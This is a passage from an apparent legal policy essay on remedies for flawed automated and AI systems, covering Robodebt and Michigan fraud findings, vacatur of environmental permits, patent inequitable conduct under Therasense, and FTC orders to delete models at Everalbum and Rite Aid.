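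The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after nearly two years. It later reviewed the old cases and found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 in which staff played some part. It reversed the wrong findings and refunded about $21 million, but it kept the software.

As in Australia, the agency cancelled individual decisions rather than the programme. The people accused had already paid, some through seized wages or tax refunds, and a few had gone bankrupt. Many had missed the deadline to appeal because they first heard of the accusation when the agency started collecting. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for breaches of their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million.

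### Whether officials feared cancellation

The Australian emails show unusually clearly how officials discussed the risk before launch. Social Services staff opposed averaging partly because they expected to lose in a tribunal, so the prospect of cancellation helped produce an honest assessment. But that department did not run the payments. The officials responsible for delivering the savings took averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and kept it in the system. A threat of voiding may work better if the people who write the assessment can also stop the launch, or at least have to publish their assessment.

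The Arkansas agency could have been honest about its algorithm with little effort. State law required only 30 days' notice and a chance for the public to comment, and a few paragraphs would have been enough to describe the algorithm. But a clear description might have brought objections from people about to lose care, and the agency may have wanted to avoid them. Nothing in the court's opinions shows that anyone at the agency weighed the risk that a court would invalidate the rule.

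### People who gain from an unlawful decision

Averaging could also work in a person's favour. Suppose a man draws the imaginary $500 benefit for 13 fortnights while earning $1,500 a fortnight, and reports none of his earnings. He spends the rest of the year abroad with no earnings and no benefit. He was entitled to nothing, so he owes the full $6,500. The software averages his $19,500 to $750 a fortnight, so the department demands only $4,225. If a court voids that demand, the department could recalculate the debt lawfully and ask for $2,275 more.

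Voiding a debt decision doesn't settle whether the person owes money, and the Robodebt settlement reflects this. A proper calculation showed that some people owed at least as much as the government had taken from them. They can claim a fixed $1,000 only if they show that the unlawful demand caused them a loss. Others answered the first letter with accurate details of their income, and the department based their debts on those details. They get nothing, because their debts were never unlawful. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, note that the first settlement also paid nothing to almost a third of the group.

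The case is harder when someone reported everything correctly, was overpaid because of a software error, and spent the money on rent. Legal systems treat this differently. In Germany, an authority generally can't withdraw an unlawful payment decision from someone who reasonably relied on it, which usually includes anyone who has already spent the money. People lose this protection if they gave false information or should obviously have noticed the mistake. Australian law generally requires the government to waive a debt caused solely by its own error if the person received the money in good faith. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the government couldn't use the common law to recover benefits it had overpaid by mistake, but Parliament then made such overpayments recoverable under Universal Credit, the new main benefit.

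The best rule is probably to cancel harmful decisions retroactively and favourable ones only for the future, unless the person lied. This is fairer to people who relied on an official decision, and it is also a better deterrent. Suppose a faulty system underpays 1,000 people by $1 million in total and overpays another 1,000 by the same amount. If a court voids every decision and the agency can collect the overpayments, they offset what it owes the underpaid people, and it loses only the administrative costs. If the overpaid people keep their money, the agency loses $1 million, which gives it a reason to test the system before using it. However, taxpayers bear that loss, and some people keep money they were never entitled to.

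The second Robodebt settlement followed a similar principle. To approve it, Beach had to set aside the court orders behind the first settlement, which removed the legal basis for $112 million that people had already received. The government agreed not to ask for the money back.

Governments also rely on their own unlawful decisions, and they can ask a legislature to make those decisions lawful. Until 2020 Australian officials used a related method that was also unlawful, income apportionment, which spread the earnings on a payslip across benefit periods that didn't match it. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to make the method lawful retrospectively, so that it would not have to recalculate a huge number of old debts. Officials who expect such a law have less reason to worry that a court will cancel their decisions.

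## Environmental permits and patents voided for poor disclosure

The Australian officials could quietly drop the legal warning about averaging because nobody outside government saw the advice. US environmental law makes that harder. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to publish a study of a major project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents can ask a court to cancel the approval if the study is poor. Similarly, inventors who hide information from the patent office can lose their patents. Both regimes have run for decades, so they show how people write assessments when they could lose the whole project over a bad one.

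### The environmental impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year, from logging plans to pipeline permits. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) estimates that 95% or more belong to categories that agencies have judged normally harmless. About 4% get an environmental assessment, a short study of whether the effects could be significant. For the remaining 1% or less, the agency writes a full environmental impact statement.

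An impact statement describes the likely harm and compares the project with alternatives. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final version before it decides. NEPA doesn't require the agency to choose the least harmful option. If a statement predicts that a dam will wipe out a local fish population, the agency can still build the dam, as long as no other law forbids it.

People with a concrete interest in the place, such as hikers who use it, can sue. The agency has already published its study, so they don't have to uncover a secret, as a defendant does when police hide a face recognition search. If the study is inadequate, the "ordinary" remedy is to void the permit (vacatur).

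### Leaving a flawed approval in force

Cancelling a permit can do damage, so judges sometimes send a faulty study back to the agency and let the project continue in the meantime. Many use a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a dispute over licence fees. They weigh how serious the agency's error is, and therefore how much doubt it casts on the decision, against the disruption that cancellation would cause.

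*Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* (2023), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, traces this test to the law on preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders that judges issue before they know who is right. Judge Richard Posner reduced that decision to a formula. A court should grant the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the chance that the plaintiff will win, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff without the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant with it. For a flawed permit, P becomes roughly the chance that the agency can't justify its approval after a proper study.

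Suppose a pipeline would do $100 million of environmental damage while the agency repeats its study, and stopping the pipeline would cost $400 million. The judge should cancel the permit only if P is above 80%. If the company hasn't started building and a pause would cost just $25 million, the threshold falls to 20%. A developer can therefore protect a badly studied project by building it fast, and some judges have cancelled approvals partly to avoid rewarding this. A company could likewise protect an untested AI system by making hospitals or benefit offices dependent on it before anyone sues.

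The Dakota Access oil pipeline benefited from already being finished when a court cancelled one of its permissions. The US Army Corps of Engineers had let it cross under a reservoir near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation after a short assessment. In 2017 a judge found gaps in the assessment but left the permission in place because he thought the Corps could probably fill them. The Corps' second attempt also fell short, and in 2020 he cancelled the permission and ordered the pipeline shut down. The appeals court upheld the cancellation, reasoning that when an agency fails to write a required impact statement, judges should doubt that it will eventually approve the project. But the court overturned the shutdown order, and the pipeline, which had carried oil since 2017, kept operating.

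In another case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted that it had not properly surveyed Sioux cultural sites at a planned uranium mine, but it kept the mine's licence in force because the tribe had not shown that mining would cause irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court, said that without the survey, the tribe might not be able to show this until the damage was done. But it didn't cancel the licence, partly because the company still lacked other permits and couldn't start mining. People harmed by an untested AI system would face the same problem if they had to prove that it was inaccurate before a court would enforce the duty to test it.

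### Seven County

The Supreme Court made cancellation much less likely in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after holding six public meetings, collecting more than 1,900 comments and writing an impact statement of over 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because the statement didn't fully analyse the extra drilling in the basin and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway might encourage.

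All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. In the majority opinion, available on FindLaw, Justice Brett Kavanaugh told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail. The board didn't have to analyse projects separate from the railway.

Kavanaugh also wrote that even a deficient study need not lead to vacatur, "at least absent reason to believe that the agency might disapprove the project" after a fuller study. This resembles *Hudson*, where the Court admitted evidence that police would have found anyway. Opponents will find the condition hard to meet because NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project, so an agency determined to build can nearly always say that a better study would have changed nothing.

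Marotta's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* suggests that the passage could be read as approval for leaving flawed permits in force. Lower courts have mostly sided with agencies since *Seven County*. Carlton Fields' *NEPA* (2025) found that challengers had won three of 17 rulings on the merits by early August 2025. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of decisions and found consistent deference, although agencies could still lose if they broke a specific rule or didn't explain themselves. In December 2025, for example, a federal court in Montana cancelled approvals for a forest project near Yellowstone. ArentFox Schiff's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* takes the ruling to mean that agencies can't leave the required analysis until after approval.

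Congress may restrict the remedy further. The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026). The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* says that under the bill's approach, courts could no longer cancel or halt a project over a NEPA violation and could only order the agency to correct its study within 180 days. The institute wants fewer cancellations but warns that banning them entirely would weaken agencies' incentive to comply.

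### Long studies and slow lawsuits

Kavanaugh blamed intrusive judges for making "litigation-averse agencies" write ever longer statements. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) reports a median of 447 pages and a mean of 661 across 656 statements, plus appendices that averaged 1,042 pages. The Council, a White House office that oversees NEPA, had set a normal limit of 150 pages for the main text, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Even counting just the text that the limit covered, only 19% of the 2018 statements kept to 150 pages. The Council lists possible lawsuits among several causes of the length, but it didn't measure how much any cause contributed.

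According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the median time from the first public notice to the final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. All of that improvement came before *Seven County* weakened the threat of cancellation, so agencies could evidently work faster without that change. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, but many of the recent statements were already under way by then.

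Fewer than 1% of federal actions under NEPA end up in court. In a passage reproduced in The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), the policy researchers Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson object that this figure is of little use for judging the effect on infrastructure because it includes tens of thousands of minor decisions. They found that 28% of the large energy and transport projects with impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 faced lawsuits.

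Agencies usually win NEPA appeals. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80%. On average, the appeals ended 4.2 years after the environmental study was published. In 2025, agencies won 22 of 32 appeals outright, lost three and had mixed results in six, according to NAEP, an association of environmental professionals.

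Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) criticises the Breakthrough Institute for drawing sweeping conclusions from this kind of data. Appeals are only a fraction of all lawsuits, and Legal Planet doubts that their success rate can show how much litigation changes what agencies do. The figures also leave out changes that agencies make to avoid being sued, such as moving a road.

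The threat of losing in court can deter agencies even if they win most cases. An agency that approved a major dam with no study would almost certainly lose, so agencies rarely try. The larger problem is that even an agency with a good study may wait years for a court to uphold it. In the earlier calculation, mistaken penalties weakened the incentive to be honest, and delay has the same effect if it hits good and bad studies equally often. Good studies may be delayed less often, since over one 13-year period agencies faced fewer lawsuits over statements that had taken longer to prepare.

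### Whether the studies improved the projects

Some of the best evidence of defensive paperwork comes from the US Forest Service. Mortimer, Stern and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental and social risks*, drew on interviews with federal employees, a survey of the agency's study team leaders and an analysis of court decisions. By law, the choice between a short assessment and a full statement depends on whether the project could significantly harm the environment. The team leaders' answers suggested that it more often depended on the risk of a lawsuit, how well the document would stand up in court, and public and political interest.

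Mortimer and colleagues found that full statements were no easier to defend in court than short assessments, and in the Breakthrough Institute's data, agencies won about 80% of challenges to each. The extra work may still have helped, because agencies presumably write full statements for the projects with the most determined opponents.

In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth*, a federal appeals court found that the Forest Service had already decided to exempt a class of forest-thinning and burning projects from individual study, and had collected data to justify that decision rather than to find out whether it was sound. *Review of NEPA Decisions*, a literature review on the Forest Service, notes that planning often takes staff and funds away from monitoring. An AI deployer could likewise spend its whole budget on a report before launch and have nothing left to look for errors afterwards.

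There is also evidence that NEPA has reduced harm. In 2016 John Ruple and Mark Capone examined impact statements for oil and gas fields in the western United States and found that the plans the government approved had lower predicted impacts than the ones companies first proposed. But the agencies made these predictions themselves, and a company that expects to bargain may start with a more harmful plan than it wants.

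Agencies can also avoid writing a full environmental impact statement by reducing a project's effects until they are no longer significant. Rerouting a road around a wetland reduces the harm, even if the company does it only to avoid two years of paperwork. An AI law could create a similar incentive by requiring a much lighter assessment for safer uses.

The Council on Environmental Quality reviewed NEPA's first 25 years in 1997 and concluded that the act had made agencies take a hard look at the consequences of their actions. It also found that many of the agencies' own NEPA staff thought colleagues treated impact statements as a compliance exercise. Later evidence seems consistent with both findings. The threat of cancellation gets studies written and published, and opponents can then use them to win changes, but there is much less evidence that the threat makes agencies frank about a project's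 weaknesses.

### Deceiving the patent office

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time. Before granting one, a patent office examiner compares the invention with earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to check that it is new and not obvious. Examiners in the United States have had about 19 hours per application on average, and the applicant usually knows the field better than the examiner. Applicants and their lawyers must therefore disclose any information they know of that is material to the decision, but they don't have to search for it.

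Patent law punishes deceit through a defence called inequitable conduct. A company accused of copying an invention can escape liability by proving that the patent's owner hid or misrepresented material information to deceive the patent office. A patent's numbered claims each define part of what it protects. Goodwin's *Therasense Decision Raises Bar for Proving Inequitable Conduct* (2011) explains that deceit about any single claim can make the whole patent unenforceable. Related patents could also become unenforceable. Judge Randall Rader of the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, called the remedy the "atomic bomb" of patent law.

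Applicants responded by disclosing too much. Suppose a patent is worth $10 million, and leaving out a barely relevant article creates a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the patent. The omission costs $10,000 on average, while adding the article to a list costs almost nothing, so a careful lawyer will list it, along with every other marginal reference the client knows about.

The US government told the Federal Circuit about an applicant who had submitted 900 references without indicating which were most relevant. At a minute each, reading them would have taken 15 of the examiner's 19 hours. An examiner may never notice a damaging article in such a list, even though it has been disclosed. Lawyers were also reluctant to explain what a reference meant, because an opponent might later call the explanation misleading.

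Examiners seem to have coped by ignoring the lists. Christopher Cotropia, Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* (2013) that when examiners rejected claims, they relied almost entirely on prior art they had found themselves.

Defendants overused the remedy as well. Christian Mammen, a patent lawyer, found that they alleged inequitable conduct in about 4% of patent cases in 2000 and 40% in 2008. The allegation cost little to make, and it could destroy a valuable patent and embarrass the other side's lawyers.

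### Therasense

The Federal Circuit tried to end what judges had called a "plague" of these allegations in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011). The case concerned a patent on blood sugar test strips. Its owner, Abbott, had told the US patent office that an earlier patent required a protective membrane on strips used with whole blood, so a strip without one was new. But in a dispute over the earlier patent's European version, the European Patent Office had been told that the membrane was optional. The US examiner never saw the European statements and granted the patent. In 2008 a trial judge held it unenforceable.

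Until then, courts had often used a sliding scale, under which strong evidence that information was important could make up for weak evidence of an intent to deceive. The Federal Circuit abolished the scale and required separate proof of both. Missing information is now material only if the patent office would have refused the claim had it known (Noonan, 2011). Musgrove (2011), in *But-For Materiality and Tightened Inequitable Conduct Standards*, adds that intent to deceive must be the "single most reasonable inference" from the evidence, so carelessness isn't enough. The materiality test doesn't protect applicants who commit "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an obviously false sworn statement.

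The court also softened the penalty. According to Jones Day's *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), a whole patent should generally become unenforceable only if the owner gained an undeserved claim through the misconduct.

Four judges dissented and wanted to keep the patent office's broader definition of materiality. Judge William Bryson argued that the new test gave applicants little reason to be candid. If hiding an article matters only when the article would have defeated the claim, an applicant who hides it mostly risks losing a claim that was never valid. Critics of the exclusionary rule had made much the same point about police, who lose only what they gained from an illegal search. Bryson's argument is strong but incomplete, because a deceitful applicant can still lose the valid claims in the same patent.

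Courts still held patents unenforceable under the stricter test in the clearest cases. When *Therasense* returned to the trial judge, he applied the test and again held the patent unenforceable. In 2021 the Federal Circuit upheld a similar ruling against Belcher Pharmaceuticals. Belcher's chief science officer had told the patent office that a particular acidity range was critical to an adrenaline injection, although the company had told the drug regulator that the same range was old. In both cases the proof came from contradictory statements to two authorities. An AI deployer could create similar evidence by telling a regulator that staff make every decision and telling investors that the software does.

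*Therasense* didn't stop applicants from submitting long lists of references. In *Patent Citations Reexamined* (2020), Jeffrey Kuhn, Kenneth Younge and Alan Marco found that a small minority of applications now produce a large majority of all patent citations, and that the cited patents have become less similar to the inventions citing them. One reason may be that the patent office didn't narrow its own disclosure rule to match the court's, despite proposing to do so in 2011 and again in 2016. Since January 2025 it has charged applicants extra for long lists, but the top fee, $800 for more than 200 items, is trivial compared with the value of a $10 million patent.

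### Materiality, intent and cure in an AI rule

Legal scholars have often used NEPA as a model for regulating AI. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), the law professor Andrew Selbst proposed that police publish "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting software that predicts crime. The statements would compare how well the available options worked and how likely each was to discriminate, and the public could comment on them. Selbst acknowledged that this wouldn't necessarily stop a police force determined to discriminate.

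Selbst was more cautious about companies in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Only the developers have the necessary information, so they can turn an assessment into an exercise in avoiding liability. He still thought the documents would help lawmakers learn how these systems are built and tested, even if compliance was imperfect.

Environmental permits and patents both face a severe, nearly all-or-nothing penalty that depends on paperwork. Writers protect themselves by including too much, because an omission can void the permit or patent and padding is easy. Generative AI makes padding even easier, so an AI rule should probably require every assessment to begin with a short, ranked list of the system's known failures.

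Lawmakers also have to decide which flaws are material. Asking whether an honest assessment would have changed the outcome only works if the law sets a standard that the system could fail. A patent examiner must reject a claim that isn't new, so a judge can work out what the examiner would have done with a missing article. NEPA and New York City's hiring law set no such standard. The Facial Recognition Act would, because it bans systems below a set level of accuracy. Where there is no standard, a law could void results if the missing information might have changed the decision, and make the deployer prove that it would not have, since the deployer holds the data. Fabricated test results should void the approval whether or not they affected the decision, as a false sworn statement can under *Therasense*.

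Intent could then determine how severe the remedy is. Under NEPA a careless study can stop a project, while *Therasense* lets careless applicants keep their patents. An AI law could suspend a system's results after a careless assessment until someone tests the system properly, and void them permanently only after a deliberate lie. Deployers would have less reason to overwhelm regulators with paperwork if an innocent omission could no longer permanently void their results.

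A few months after *Therasense*, Congress gave patent owners a way to correct mistakes. They can ask the patent office to consider information that was missing or wrong in the original application. If the patent survives, courts generally can't hold it unenforceable because of that information. But the owner must finish the process before suing anyone for infringement, and it is too late to start once an opponent has made a detailed allegation in court.

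Under a similar rule for AI, a deployer that discovered a faulty test could run a proper one and keep whatever results the new test supported, as long as the deployer reported the problem before anyone else exposed it. This would serve the same purpose as Kaplow and Shavell's discount for self-reporting. But the cure would have to include a real test, not just better paperwork like the corrected notice in Arkansas.

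## Model deletion orders by the US Federal Trade Commission

Since 2019, US companies that train software on data they had no right to use have risked an FTC order to delete the software along with the data, much as a patent owner who deceives the patent office can lose the whole patent. Nearly all of the FTC's deletion orders respond to how a company obtained its data. The exception is the order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which followed a complaint about a failure to test but left the untested model largely untouched.

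### From fines to deletion

In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle claims that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent, but it kept the software it had trained on that data. Wilf-Townsend recounts that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, dissented, partly because a fine would not reverse the added value of an algorithm trained on "ill-gotten data". Facebook had agreed that summer to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC order, and it also kept the face recognition technology at issue.

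The FTC issued its first deletion order in November 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had taken profile data on more than 50 million Facebook users and used it to target political advertising. The company had already collapsed and did not defend itself, so the order probably had no effect on it, but the FTC later used similar wording against other companies. Together, the lists compiled by Wilf-Townsend and Lee name 11 companies that received deletion orders between 2019 and January 2025.

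The table compares seven of these orders. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. Edmodo ran an online platform for schools, Ring is Amazon's home camera company, and Avast sells antivirus software.

| Company | Alleged breach | What it had to delete | Payment | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Took Facebook data through an app that promised not to collect identifying details | The data and any work product based on it, including algorithms | None | None |
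| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Photos from closed accounts, face data, and models built with app users' faces | None | None |
| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data without proper notice or parents' consent | The data and models built with it | $1.5 million | None |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collected schoolchildren's data without parents' consent | The data and models built with it | $6 million, suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay | None |
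| Ring (2023) | Gave staff and contractors access to customers' private videos | Recordings and face data from before March 2018, and models built from reviewing the recordings | $5.8 million | None |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Used face recognition on shoppers without reasonable precautions | Shoppers' images and any data or models derived from them | None | Had to tell recipients to delete the images and anything derived from them |
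| Avast (2024) | Sold browsing data after promising to block tracking | The data and models or software based on it | $16.5 million | Had to tell recipients to delete the data |

The payments depended largely on which law a company had broken. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel explained in 2022 that the FTC can't fine a company for a first violation of its general consumer protection law but can for a first violation of the children's privacy law. WW therefore paid a penalty and Everalbum didn't. Ring and Avast agreed in their settlements to pay money for their customers.

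The FTC has not always asked for deletion when it could have. On the day it announced the Ring settlement, it also announced one with Amazon, which it accused of keeping children's voice recordings to train its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon paid $25 million and agreed not to do any further training on recordings it should have deleted, but it kept the models it had already trained. Even Ring could keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible". None of the 11 orders made a leading AI developer delete its main model.

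### Everalbum: deletion because of the data

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photographs. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them and let users label each person. The company used publicly available software at first, but soon began building its own. According to the FTC, between September 2017 and August 2019 it took millions of faces from users' photographs and combined them with faces from public datasets to make four training datasets. The FTC alleged that Everalbum used the resulting technology in the app and, in one case, in the services it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

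The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived its users. From July 2018 the company told them that it would not apply face recognition to their photographs unless they switched it on, but the FTC said that only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union had a choice. For everyone else the feature was on by default, and they could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

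The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete its "face embeddings", lists of numbers that describe a face, for any user who had not expressly agreed to them. It also had 90 days to delete any model it had built "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. It had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury.

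The order let Everalbum keep the embeddings of users who had consented, but it made no such exception for models. The clause on models covered information from everyone who had used the app, so on a literal reading Everalbum had to delete even a model it had trained only on data from people who had agreed. This made the order easier to apply, because nobody had to sort four datasets by user, but it also meant that the order could cover models the deception had not affected.

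The order may not have hurt the company much. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, Ever had closed in August 2020, five months before the FTC announced the settlement. Everalbum paid no fine, kept its past earnings and didn't admit the allegations. It could also train a replacement on faces from other sources and go on selling face recognition to businesses. The FTC made the order final in May 2021 by four votes to none.

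If a company can replace a deleted model, it loses only the price of the replacement and the sales it misses in the meantime. Suppose a model will bring in $100 million, and the company can train a lawful substitute for $6 million while losing $5 million in sales. Deletion then costs the company $11 million. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss is $3.3 million, compared with $30 million if the company could never replace the model. Deletion deters most when the company can't replace the unlawful data, or when training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as it does for the largest language models.

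### Rite Aid: a failure to test

In 2018 Rite Aid bought face recognition software from two vendors to spot people it suspected of shoplifting and other crimes. It built a database of "persons of interest", and employees received an alert when a store camera picked up someone who seemed to match. In December 2023 the FTC accused the company of failing to test the software's accuracy before deploying it. The agency also alleged that Rite Aid had failed to enforce rules on image quality, train its staff properly, track false alerts or address the greater risk of errors for women and people of colour.

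Lee describes results one might expect from an untested system. The software matched a Black woman with an image that Rite Aid had labelled "a white lady with blonde hair". One enrolled face set off alerts in California, Michigan and New York within 24 hours, and an employee stopped and searched a child because of a false match.

The FTC had no AI assessment law to enforce, so it argued that using the system without reasonable precautions was an unfair business practice. It had never before made that argument about a company's use of AI. The lack of a test was only one of several failures, but this order came closer than any other FTC deletion order to enforcing pre-deployment assessment.

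Under the settlement, Rite Aid had to delete the photographs and videos of shoppers that it had collected while running the system, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to tell any company that had received the images to delete them and anything derived from them, which could include a vendor's model trained on the images. But the vendors were not parties to the settlement, and Lee thinks it is unclear what would have happened if they had refused.

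The order did not cover the model that had produced the false matches, unless somebody had trained it further on those images. The vendors could keep selling it to other shops without testing it. This was defensible, since the FTC's case was about how Rite Aid had used the software, and another shop might have used it well. But it meant that Rite Aid could have skipped the test without risking the deletion of the model itself.

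Other parts of the order better addressed Rite Aid's failure to test the system. The order barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which took away the benefit it had hoped to gain. Deleting the images and the data derived from them would also have emptied the list of suspects and probably erased the records of past matches. That is more like excluding evidence from an unlawful police search than destroying a model. Nobody will learn whether the order would have made Rite Aid test its next system, because the chain closed its last stores in 2025.

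Lee sees the case as a mix of her two categories. The FTC objected to how Rite Aid used the software, as in use-based deletion. But it chose what to delete by tracing the data, even though it hadn't accused the company of collecting the images unlawfully.

### Whether the FTC has the power

The FTC Act lets the agency ask a court for a permanent injunction, an order that controls a company's future conduct. For decades the agency also used this power to recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency could not use the power this way.

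In Jotwell, Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have been developing deletion orders to replace a remedy they lost in *AMG Capital*. The decision may explain why the FTC turned to deletion more often, but not why it started, because the Cambridge Analytica order came about 17 months before the decision and the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement three months before it.

Wilf-Townsend is confident that deletion survives *AMG Capital* because it only controls future conduct. FTC officials' own justifications for the remedy weaken that argument. Rebecca Slaughter, another commissioner, called it "disgorgement", and Chopra said the Everalbum order made the company forfeit "the fruits of its deception". A company fighting an order could quote both of them to argue that the order's real purpose was to take away past gains. The agency would have a stronger case if it could show that keeping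 the model would cause further harm, for instance by revealing private details from its training data. This would be harder to show for a face recognition model that can't reproduce anyone's photograph.

No court has had to rule on the question, because Cambridge Analytica didn't contest its case and the other companies agreed to their orders. Gesser and colleagues point out that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not impose. It can also ask for "fencing-in" measures, which go beyond the original violation to prevent new ones.

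According to Goland's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), the FTC has claimed broad authority to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". If a company refuses to settle, a judge will have to decide whether this authority covers destroying a model because of a small part of its training data. In 2022 the agency raised the possibility of writing deletion into a regulation, but never adopted one.

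### The case for deletion

Slaughter argued that companies should not profit from data they collected illegally, or from any algorithm they built with it. She hoped companies tempted to train AI on such data would see from the orders that it was "not worth it". Chopra called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" after the YouTube and Facebook settlements, in which the companies paid but kept their technology.

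Supporters also think large companies care more about deletion than about fines. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser who now runs the Signal Foundation, said in CyberScoop's *The FTC’s biggest AI enforcement tool?* that such companies would hardly notice $5 million, but "the data and the models are where the money is".

Hutson and Winters (2024) also argue, in *America’s Next “Stop Model!”*, that the threat of deletion gives companies a reason to find out where a model's training data came from. In their view, it also strengthens the position of regulators, who usually know much less about a model than its developer does. They would use deletion against harmful models as well as those built on unlawful data.

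Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this. A company that loses its data but keeps its model can even use that model to train the next one. A face recognition developer, for instance, could use its old model to help produce artificial faces for a new training set. A fine could in theory be large enough to offset that advantage, but the company could pay it and keep using the model.

### How much unlawful data should condemn a model

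Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the orders ignore proportion. Shakespeare's complete works amount to about 1.2 million tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare's works would make up about 0.000009% of that. If OpenAI had used them unlawfully, the FTC's usual wording would require it to delete the whole model, although the model would write computer code just as well without them. Unlawful use of a single 500-word blog post would also require OpenAI to delete the whole model.

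A rule that strict could discourage companies from building useful models at all. It would also be dangerous in private lawsuits, where a claimant has no duty to consider the public interest. If someone who suffered $1,000 of harm has even a 1% chance of getting a court to order the deletion of a $1 billion model, the developer faces an expected loss of $10 million and may pay a large settlement to avoid it.

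Wilf-Townsend therefore proposes a test in which judges and regulators start by roughly estimating the model's value and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, as was probably true of Cambridge Analytica's models, deletion would usually be appropriate. Regulators should still take some care, because a developer that values its model highly can pay a private claimant not to enforce a deletion order, but can't pay a regulator to do the same.

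If the unlawful data contributed little, a judge would consider the developer's conduct. Repeated, knowing violations could justify deletion, while a developer that had relied in good faith on a supplier's assurances would have a strong argument against it. The judge would then weigh the harm of keeping the model against the harm of destroying it, including harm to the public. Wilf-Townsend compares this to disputes over a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. If the building's owner didn't know and moving the wall would be very expensive, courts often let the building stand and make its owner pay.

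Finally, the judge would look for a milder remedy than deletion. The developer might filter the model's outputs, train it further to avoid certain answers, or pay a fee each time it reproduced protected material. These measures rarely work perfectly, and courts may struggle to supervise them, so a judge could sometimes choose deletion simply because it is easier to administer.

Kaminski replies that estimating how much of a model's value comes from unlawful data would bring back the problem that made deletion attractive. Suppose a start-up further trains a general language model on 50,000 medical records it had no right to use. The product earns $10 million a year. The start-up says it would have earned $8 million without the records, and the regulator says $2 million. To find out who is right, experts might have to build a second version without the records and guess how well it would have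 sold.

The estimate would be easy in the Shakespeare and Cambridge Analytica cases, where even a large error wouldn't change the answer. Kaminski's objection is strongest for specialised products built on general models. Wilf-Townsend admits that those cases are difficult but expects courts to manage, as they do when calculating unlawful profits. The delay would still matter because the company could keep earning from the model while experts argued over the estimate.

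The first step of the test does not help when the violation is a missing assessment. A company that never tests its model may have trained it entirely on lawful data, in which case none of the model's value comes from the breach. A judge would have to rely on the company's conduct, the likely harm and the alternatives, such as an order to stop using the model until someone tests it.

### Who loses when a model disappears

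Lee objects to deletion because many AI products combine work from several companies. As Kaminski summarises the objection, deletion often has little effect on the wrongdoer and can disproportionately harm others who rely on the same model.

Suppose a data broker sells unlawfully collected records to a developer, which trains a model that 200 businesses use. Deleting the model hurts the developer and the 200 businesses, while the broker keeps the money from the sale. Deletion would be just as poorly targeted if one of the 200 businesses used the model to discriminate against its customers. The other 199 would lose a tool they had used lawfully, and the offender could switch to a competing model.

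Lee accepts that a remedy like a recall may still be justified if the offence is egregious or the possible harm is great. Her argument is weaker when the developer is at fault and earns most of the money from the model. A court could also give innocent customers time to switch. But her argument is a strong reason not to use deletion against deployers that skip an assessment, since they often rent their software and have no model to delete.

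A deletion order cannot fully remove a model once its developer has published the weights. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order against Meta, for example, would not bind the many people who have downloaded its Llama models. A developer could make deletion less useful as a remedy by giving its model away.

### The Commission since January 2025

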